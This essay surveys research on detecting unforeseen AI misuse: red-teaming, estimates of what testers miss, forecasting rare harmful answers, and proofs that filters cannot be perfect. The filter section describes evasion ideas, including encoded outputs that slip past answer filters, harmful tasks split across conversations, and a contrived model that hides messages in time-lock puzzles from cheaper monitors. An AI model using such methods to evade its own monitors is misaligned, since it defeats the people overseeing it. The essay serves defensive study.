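Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. The lower reliability matters for safety because a dangerous new ability is likely to show up first on difficult tasks.

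When the search stopped, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of reliability, but it also suggests that running the same scientist again would not reveal what it tends to miss. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. They covered many of the same subjects and added stranger ones, such as a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

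Discovering an unforeseen ability does not by itself reveal how people could misuse it. If the scientist discovered that a model could imitate each member of a family after reading a few of their messages, the ability might appear in the archive under creative writing, and someone would need to know about fraud to see the danger. The experiments also used only single questions and answers in text, so they could not have revealed an ability to carry out a long operation like GTG-1002. Lu and colleagues propose the method as a supplement to existing safety tests.

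Automated searches also often pile up individual failures without explaining what they have in common. *ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses this with software that divides its effort between exploring new areas and looking more closely at failures it has already found, then groups related failures into recurring patterns. For monitoring, a pattern is more useful than a single case because a developer can turn it into an indicator. But the method relies on answers that software can verify, and whether an answer helps a criminal is often a matter of judgement.

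### Exercises with people who know crime

Specialists in crime know what offenders want and how they work. In February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government for two days. The organisers had collected possible AI crimes from research, news and fiction, and small groups could add their own. The groups rated each crime for its harm, the criminal's profit, how feasible it was and how hard it would be to stop. Fake audio and video ranked highest of about 20 crimes, as Greatrix reported in *AI enabled future crime* (2020).

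That ranking has held up well, since cloned voices and faked videos are now familiar tools of fraud. But deepfakes were already known in 2019, so the participants had mostly picked an important item from existing lists rather than discovered a new one.

The scoring also worked against unfamiliar methods. The organisers added each crime's feasibility to its difficulty of prevention, added its harm to its profit, and ranked it by the lower of the two totals. A devastating crime that seemed infeasible therefore ranked low. Ranking crimes this way makes sense for a police force with a limited budget, but a method that nobody yet knows how to carry out will seem infeasible too.

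CREST, a British research centre on security threats, finds that police and security organisations rarely plan with long-term scenarios. Those that look further ahead tend to extrapolate from past trends, and CREST recommends that they practise with imagined futures instead.

Imagined futures can also stay close to what people have already written. In *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti selected 18 of 305 publications from 2020 to 2025, used them to help develop three attack scenarios, and asked experts whether the scenarios were plausible. Writers can combine published ideas in new ways, but a plausibility check may remove the strangest scenarios, and one of those could later happen, as Hamas's attack did.

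Participants sometimes go beyond the scenario they are given. In October 2025, officials, infrastructure operators, companies and academics met in Singapore to discuss a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks that began at one company and spread to essential services. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that the exercise was about crime, but that participants also raised a broader problem: an incident often unfolds before anyone knows who is responsible or what they want. The discussion exposed a weakness in monitoring rather than a new method of misuse. Fraud teams, police and intelligence services watch for different things, and each may assume that an unclear incident is someone else's responsibility.

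*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. A second round introduced an open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards. The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. The exercise was useful for testing the response to a warning, but it could not discover a method of misuse because the organisers had written the misuse into the script.

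Analysts can also start from new products instead of imagined crimes. Accelerated Capability Environment's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI* describes reports that the UK's Home Office commissioned on how criminals could use AI products in four areas. Analysts could also go through an archive like Lu and colleagues' and ask which criminals would want each new ability.

### Estimating what the red team missed

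A red team can partly estimate how much it has missed by counting how often its findings repeat. If nearly every new report describes a familiar problem, the team has probably found most of what it is likely to find. If many problems have turned up only once, there are probably others it hasn't found.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number. According to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, Alan Turing developed the idea during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes. I. J. Good later published it.

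Suppose a red team reports 200 findings, including repeats. Of these, 30 describe problems that appeared only once, and the other 170 describe 40 problems that appeared several times. The estimate is:

chance that the next finding is new ≈ findings seen once ÷ all findings = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

To see why this works, suppose one of the 200 findings is removed at random. There is a 15% chance that it is one of the 30, which are unlike any of the other findings, so it would have been new to a team that had only the remaining 199. The 201st finding is in almost the same position, but the team has one more finding to compare it with, so on average the estimate is slightly too high.

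Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using the estimate to decide when software is ready for release. They tested it on simulated software with 20 equally common defects. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, while the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 27.7%. But the estimate is an upper bound only on average. It was below the true value in 47% of the simulated samples of 25 reports, so a red team that calculates 15% can't be confident that the real figure is no higher.

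The team also has to count repeats. If it merged its 200 findings into a list of 70 separate problems, each would appear once and the estimate would rise to 100%. Even a correct estimate of 15% does not show whether the team has missed one fairly common problem or thousands of rare ones, or how harmful the missed problems are.

### Why the estimate fails against adversaries

The calculation assumes that the next finding comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress this when they compare their work with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer's results show how often the fuzzer would encounter a defect, which may be a poor guide to how often a user would. *STADS* similarly limits its guarantee to errors within the fuzzer's search space.

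Criminals, unlike a red team's testers, choose methods for profit. Suppose one method of fraud would account for 1 in 10,000 of a red team's findings if the team worked forever. A team with 200 findings has a 2% chance of having seen it. If a criminal discovers that the method is profitable and sells it to others, it might soon account for half of all fraud attempts. Nobody could have predicted this from the red team's figures.

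Fixing the known problems makes the red team's estimate less accurate. If the developer blocks all 70 problems on its list, any successful attack must use a method that isn't on it. The chance that the next successful method is new is then 100%, while the red team estimated 15%.

The estimate still helps the developer decide what to do next. If it is 15%, the same team would probably find more with more time. If it is close to zero, the developer would do better to bring in different people or a different model. Lu and colleagues found that Claude proposed types of task that GPT-4o had not reached in 5,000 rounds, which shows how a change can help.

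### Forecasting rare answers

Red teams also miss harmful behaviour because it is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, a test with 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A million requests from the public would almost certainly produce it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request it nearly always refuses can still have a small chance of success. They call this chance the elicitation probability. The method measures it for every request in the test, then works out how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases.

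For example, suppose the most effective of 100 requests draws a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts (10⁻⁸), and the most effective of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the best of 10,000 would succeed once in 100 attempts, and the best of 100,000 about once in 10. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests might have seen no harmful answers, but could still foresee them appearing as the number of requests grew.

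If one request in *n* has an elicitation probability of at least *p*, then −log(−log *p*) rises roughly linearly with log *n*. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values in the test and extended it.

They tried this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, 72% were that close. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and these were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

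The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many requests to a cheap model and fewer requests to an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

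These forecasts require someone to define the behaviour first, because the software can't calculate a probability without classifying each answer as an example of that behaviour or not. In most of the tests on dangerous substances, the researchers looked for one particular answer or a key word in it. They could forecast how often a model would reveal listed information, but not that someone would use the model for a harm missing from the list. The Good–Turing estimate, by contrast, needs no description of the unseen problems, but it doesn't show what they are.

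Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test and that attackers would not adapt. They suggest that a developer could keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release to see how close the model is to giving a harmful answer. For a rare behaviour already on the list, this could give some warning before the first case.

### What red-teaming can prove

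A red team can prove that a harm is possible by producing it, but it can't rule out others. Feffer and colleagues complain that companies and regulators often treat red-teaming as if it could. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The definition did not specify who should take part, which harms they should look for or what should happen afterwards.

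All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems adequately. An internal team may hesitate to recommend blocking its own company's product, and an external team usually has no power to block it. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

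*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI red-teaming has become too narrow. Red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, but AI red teams focus on technical flaws in models. They could easily miss a scheme like the fake dating apps, which did not depend on such a flaw.

Microsoft's red team aims to go beyond testing the model alone by imitating real attacks on complete products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. This addresses some of the complaint about narrowness, but finding no problems still does not prove that a product is safe. People who work at AI companies also value outside testers. In a survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that companies building the most advanced AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

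Feffer and colleagues also want to keep red-teaming, which they call necessary but perhaps insufficient, and they offer a list of questions for each stage. Before an exercise, for instance, the organisers should state which threats it covers and what would count as success. Afterwards, they should report what it cost, what it found and how the developer will fix the problems. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name important risks that the team knowingly left untested, so that readers don't assume untested areas are safe.

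Developers' own safety evaluations still depend heavily on lists. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests that Amazon built around three critical thresholds. One concerns models that could fully automate AI research, so testers gave Nova 2.0 Lite research tasks to do alone in a closed environment and recorded how it planned and wrote code.

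Some current testing is more open-ended, such as the testing in the EU's code of practice and AISI's Zero Energy test. But many governments can't yet do this work themselves. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises had to rely on the developer's account of FlowGPT's risks, and they made independent technical expertise one of their priorities.

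## Do general capabilities make new methods of misuse unavoidable?

Nobody can list in advance every way to misuse a general-purpose AI system, but that doesn't mean monitoring will miss the unlisted ones. A red team can't show that it has found every method. Some researchers think no amount of testing could show this, because a system that can help with almost any task can also help with almost any method of causing harm.

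### The argument from generality

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose AI system can help with an open-ended range of tasks.
2. A method of misuse is a combination of tasks.
3. Any list of indicators is finite.
4. Therefore, some method of misuse is always missing from the list.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made an early case for the premise about open-ended tasks. They argued that developers can predict how much better a larger model will be on average, but not which specific abilities it will have. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model with 175 billion was correct 80%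 of the time. The researchers compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

Ganguli and colleagues also argued that a model's ability can stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. They gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each person would reoffend. Nobody had designed the models for this task, and the researchers think language models should not do it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program that scored defendants in Florida. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model's false predictions of reoffending were more skewed against Black defendants than COMPAS's were. The researchers concluded that people can easily adapt such models "for purposes not anticipated by their creators".

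The writer Derek Thompson has used a similar argument to support government restrictions on AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe his view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because some of its risks emerge without even its developers knowing.

The weak point of the argument is its inference that a finite list must miss some method. This follows if each entry describes only one method, but a single indicator can cover an unlimited number of them. "An urgent payment to a new account" applies to every fraud that ends in such a payment, including those nobody has invented yet. The argument therefore proves that nobody can describe every method in advance, but not that some method will escape every indicator.

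### How many combinations are there?

The number of possible combinations is enormous even if attackers never invent a new technique. Anthropic's study of banned accounts matched their activity to 482 catalogued sub-techniques. These can form:

- 482 × 481 ÷ 2 = 115,921 pairs
- 482⁵ ≈ 26 trillion ordered sequences of five, or about 25.5 trillion if no step repeats

An analyst who spent one minute on each pair would need about a year of full-time work. The sequences of five would take more than 800,000 years, even at one second each.

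Most of these sequences would be useless to an attacker. For example, an intruder can't copy files from a computer before gaining access to it. Many of the rest differ only in details that don't matter to a defender. But the count leaves out new techniques, harms other than cyberattacks, and sequences of more than five steps.

All 26 trillion sequences are built from the same 482 parts, so a team that could watch for every part would have at least one indicator for each sequence. But many parts are weak evidence of how dangerous an attacker is. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk attackers used common techniques, such as targeted phishing, about equally often. A few techniques were more informative. Extracting stored passwords from a victim's computer, for instance, was three to five times as common among the highest-risk attackers as in the whole group. Defenders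 can therefore do without a list of all 26 trillion sequences, but they need a way to judge which combinations of weak signs deserve attention.

An unlisted method may also fail, or attackers may not want to use it. A criminal has little reason to develop a new fraud while a familiar one still makes money, and OpenAI and Microsoft have mostly seen attackers use AI to speed up old methods. An effective new method can also trigger an old indicator, as some attacks did in the test of Snort's outdated rules. How often new methods will succeed depends on what attackers try and what defenders can observe, so it can't be determined by counting combinations.

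### Steps that many methods share

The strongest reply to the argument is that many methods require the same few steps. A fraudster has to receive the money, an intruder has to enter the network, and someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials. An indicator for one of these steps can therefore cover methods that nobody has imagined.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens is already available online, and that the hard parts of a biological attack are obtaining materials, growing cells safely and spreading the weapon. In their 2026 essay, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous materials. A supplier can screen orders without knowing whether or how a customer used AI to plan an attack.

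Suppose fraudsters have 20 ways to choose victims, 10 ways to contact them, 30 stories to tell and 5 ways to receive the money. That makes 20 × 10 × 30 × 5 = 30,000 possible methods. A list of whole methods would need 30,000 entries, but a bank that watches the payment routes needs only 5 indicators, because every method uses one of those 5 routes. The table shows what happens when a fraudster invents something new.

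| Invention | New methods it creates | New methods covered by the 5 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| A 31st story | 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 | All 1,000 |
| An 11th way to contact victims | 20 × 30 × 5 = 3,000 | All 3,000 |
| A 6th way to receive money | 20 × 10 × 30 = 6,000 | None |

AI is very good at producing new stories, but this bank can ignore them. However, the bank's protection depends entirely on the payment step, so one new payment route opens 6,000 methods that it does not monitor. The indicators also only flag payments, and staff or software still have to decide whether each one is fraudulent.

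### When a shared step stops working

AI can remove a warning sign by making the step that produces it unnecessary. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit scientists, which an observer could have noticed. The rocket group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers, so an observer watching for recruitment might have seen nothing. AI can replace expertise and office work more easily than materials or a bank account, so indicators based on physical goods and payments should stay useful longer than indicators based on who has joined a group.

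Some harms may have no scarce step. For example, a campaign of cloned-voice calls that only spreads distrust requires no payment and no dangerous materials. A phone company might notice the number of calls, but large businesses also make thousands.

A shared step can also be common in innocent activity. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 20,000 go to new accounts, including all 50 frauds. If the bank flags every payment to a new account, only 1 in 400 flagged payments is a fraud. If it flags only those that are also large and urgent, it might flag 1,000 payments and catch 40 frauds, or 1 in 25. The bank then has far fewer payments to check, but it misses 10 frauds.

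AI developers have the same problem with requests about computer security, because defending a network involves much of the same work as attacking one. Anthropic now directs some higher-risk requests through a verification programme for defenders, according to Guru and colleagues. The company can then consider who is asking as well as what they ask for. A verified customer can still misuse the access or have it stolen.

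Attackers also adapt to what defenders watch. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, suggested reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, but warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. A changing threshold would be harder to learn. Cohen added that even a virus that avoids detection might have to make dangerous requests so rarely that it spreads slowly.

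The same applies to fraud. If a bank checks every transfer above £1,000, a thief who wants to take £20,000 without triggering a check needs at least 20 transfers. That takes more time or more accounts, and the series of transfers may itself become a warning sign. A monitor can therefore reduce harm even when attackers know how it works.

An indicator can become less useful even if no one tries to evade it. Using Claude to move through a victim's network was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker in Guru and colleagues' data. They expect such techniques to stop distinguishing the most dangerous attackers if less skilled attackers keep adopting them.

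AI developers often can't observe the shared step. Someone can plan a fraud with a chatbot and make the payment through a bank that has no connection to the developer. Few of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. Other attackers may have done that work without Claude, and the victim's security team would be better placed to notice it. Monitoring shared steps therefore depends heavily on banks, suppliers and network operators.

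### What Cohen proved about viruses

Several mathematical proofs show that, under certain conditions, no detector can be perfect, which seems to support a more pessimistic conclusion. The oldest is Cohen's proof about viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs.

Cohen imagined a detector that could correctly tell whether any program was a virus. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that ran the detector on itself, then spread if it was classified as harmless and infected nothing if it was classified as a virus. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

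The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. As Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Its designer has to choose a balance between false alarms and missed viruses. Evans also notes that the proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could simulate a program until it stopped or began to repeat itself, but this would take impossibly long.

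Cohen wrote that defenders can detect any particular virus, although an attacker can get around any particular detector. He proposed accepting some false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number of others. His proof is therefore a reason to keep updating a detector rather than abandon it.

Instead of examining a program's code, defenders can watch what it does. Cohen was cautious about this approach because viruses use the same computer services as legitimate programs. Under his definition, even a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, counts as a virus when it produces a new version of itself. Evans is more optimistic about software that watches a program and blocks harmful actions as they happen. He thinks such software could in theory be perfect, but someone would have to define harmful behaviour precisely, in a way that doesn't also block useful work.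 AI developers face much the same difficulty when they write a misuse policy.

### What a filter can't tell from an answer

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to language models. It starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No filter can therefore perfectly judge all the code that a model might read or write. Like Cohen's proof, this argument assumes an idealised computer, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones.

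They therefore proved a separate result for texts of limited length, which a postcard can illustrate. Suppose two friends have agreed that "the roses are in bloom" stands for a forbidden message. A censor who reads only the postcard can't know this. If the friends could have agreed on any code, every innocent sentence might stand for something forbidden, so a censor who must never let a forbidden message through would have to stop every postcard.

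Glukhov and colleagues proved the same about a filter that reads only a model's answers. If at least one text is permitted and at least one is forbidden, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A filter that must block forbidden texts in every possible code therefore has to block everything, and the only alternative is to allow everything.

This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The model must be able to apply any code a user describes, the user must be able to decode the answer, and the filter must treat a coded text as forbidden without knowing which code the user has. Real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, and in Anthropic's tests, some disguises made a model's answers much less accurate.

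The proof also does not cover a filter that reads the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's newer classifier does, or one that reads a model's internal activations. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge both gaps but expect other problems to remain, particularly that a user can still split a harmful task into harmless parts and request them in separate conversations.

The user does need to know which parts to request and how to assemble them. In the researchers' example, a model may output only single letters. Those letters can spell any text, but they are useless to someone who doesn't already know what to write. The technique should therefore help experts more than novices. A monitor that links several conversations might still detect a pattern.

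Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it. They recommend established security measures, including restricting access and monitoring users, so they do not regard their proofs as a case against monitoring.

### The price of a cheap filter

Developers want filters that need much less computation than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no such filter can protect every possible model.

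Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The best-known version involves calculating

r^(2^t) mod *n*

This means starting with a number *r* and squaring it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The puzzle's maker chooses *n* by multiplying two large prime numbers, and can use those primes as a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers does not speed this up.

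Ball and colleagues proved that someone could construct a model and a set of harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model could tell apart from innocent ones, provided the innocent requests are varied enough for the harmful ones to blend in. For example, suppose a message is hidden in a puzzle that takes 1,000 steps to solve. A model that can spend 10,000 steps on a request could read the message, but a filter limited to 100 steps could not.

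The researchers designed their imaginary model to look for hidden messages and act on them, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that such a model can exist, but it does not show that Claude or ChatGPT works this way. It also assumes that the filter cannot examine the model's internal workings while checking a request. Google and Anthropic use activation probes that do examine a model's internal workings, so the theorem does not rule these probes out, although they have other weaknesses.

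Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters on answers that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In their proof, the harm in an answer is hidden from both and becomes apparent only in the outside world. They again constructed the model and the definition of harm to make the proof work. As a more realistic example, they describe a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. A filter might not detect the consequences until someone carries out the plan.

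One defense of artificial examples draws on the history of computer security. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum by using a kind of flaw that had once seemed mainly theoretical. This is a good reason not to depend on a single filter that uses little computing power. But investigators can also use evidence of what happened outside the conversation.

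### Inside the model or outside it?

Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so safety has to be part of the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, because the model often lacks the information it would need to judge a request.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email. The email may contain only a link and an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the harmful part is the page behind the link. A model that has only the text can't distinguish it from a normal office email. To ensure a model never helped with phishing, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

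These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ball and colleagues compare a model's own judgement with a filter placed around it, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with protecting email systems, social media and other places where attackers use a model's output. A better-behaved model could refuse an obviously harmful request, but it could not check a web page it has not been shown.

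Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They also think that reviewing accounts after the fact is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may know about an attack that has since taken place. Their argument is mainly against expecting a model to recognise misuse from a single request, and it is compatible with the kind of investigation that Anthropic and OpenAI do.

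The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to any general rule about where defences belong, arguing that some measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it. This seems right for biology, where a developer can refuse the most dangerous requests and a supplier can check orders for materials. If one fails to recognise an unfamiliar method, the other may still stop it.

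### Limiting what people can do with AI

A government that accepts the argument from generality could try to make AI less general, or restrict who can use the most capable systems. Either step would reduce the number of possible methods of misuse without anyone having to list them.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes controls on nuclear weapons partly enforceable. The basic techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, a government would need increasingly strict controls on who can release and use models. They accept that restricting access may briefly help by giving defenders time to prepare, but warn that such controls rely on a single chokepoint, and that one breakthrough that made training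 much cheaper could defeat them.

Training costs can fall quickly, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes. One estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more and more small organisations, and eventually perhaps individuals.

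Limiting a model's abilities also affects legitimate users. Removing its knowledge of viruses might hinder someone planning an attack, but it would also hinder students and scientists working on treatments. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use–misuse trade-off. Limiting an ability is easiest to justify when few people need it and the possible harm is very large, and hardest to justify for something like writing emails.

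### Preparing for methods nobody has foreseen

Bernardi and colleagues propose that society should also adapt to AI by reducing the harm that a given ability causes once people have it. They compare this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others protect people from the warming that still occurs. They think limits on AI will become less effective as more organisations can build advanced systems, but they do not want adaptation to replace those limits.

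They divide adaptation into three types, which intervene at different points between the use of AI and its final effects. The table applies them to fraud with cloned voices.

| Type of adaptation | Example | Would it help against an unfamiliar fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: making harmful use more difficult or costly | Phone companies check who is opening hundreds of new lines | Only if the fraud needs many phone lines |
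| Defence: making the attempt less likely to succeed | A bank delays large first payments to new accounts | Yes, if the victim pays through a new account |
| Remedy: reducing the damage afterwards | A bank traces the money and compensates the victim | Yes, if someone recognises the loss |

Measures that take effect later in an attack generally depend less on the attacker's method. A hospital with working backups can recover its records without having anticipated how an intruder would get in, whether through a stolen password or an unknown software flaw. But a careful attacker may try to destroy the backups too.

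Adaptation still requires some foresight. Bernardi and colleagues advise planners to begin with a specific use, harm or effect, so planners also work from a list. But a list of harms can be shorter than a list of methods and may change more slowly, as the 2018 forecast of AI misuse suggested. A new kind of harm is still difficult to handle because nobody has planned a remedy for it, though general preparations can help. For example, if a hospital gives patients a trusted number to call back, they can check a suspicious call whether the caller wants money or only to cause confusion.

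Adaptation can work even when a new tool gives attackers a great advantage. One example from Kapoor and Narayanan is programs that automatically search software for flaws. Anyone can download these programs, which have long worked at a scale that people can't match. Software developers now use them to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that teenagers could once take major websites offline.

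The main difficulty is getting enough people to prepare. An AI company can change its own classifier, but adaptation also depends on schools, hospitals, power companies and small government offices, many of which have weak security. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been poor at the funding and coordination this would require. In an earlier essay, they point out that defences outside AI companies put the burden of misuse on the rest of society. They think developers should bear some of that burden but see no legal way to make them.
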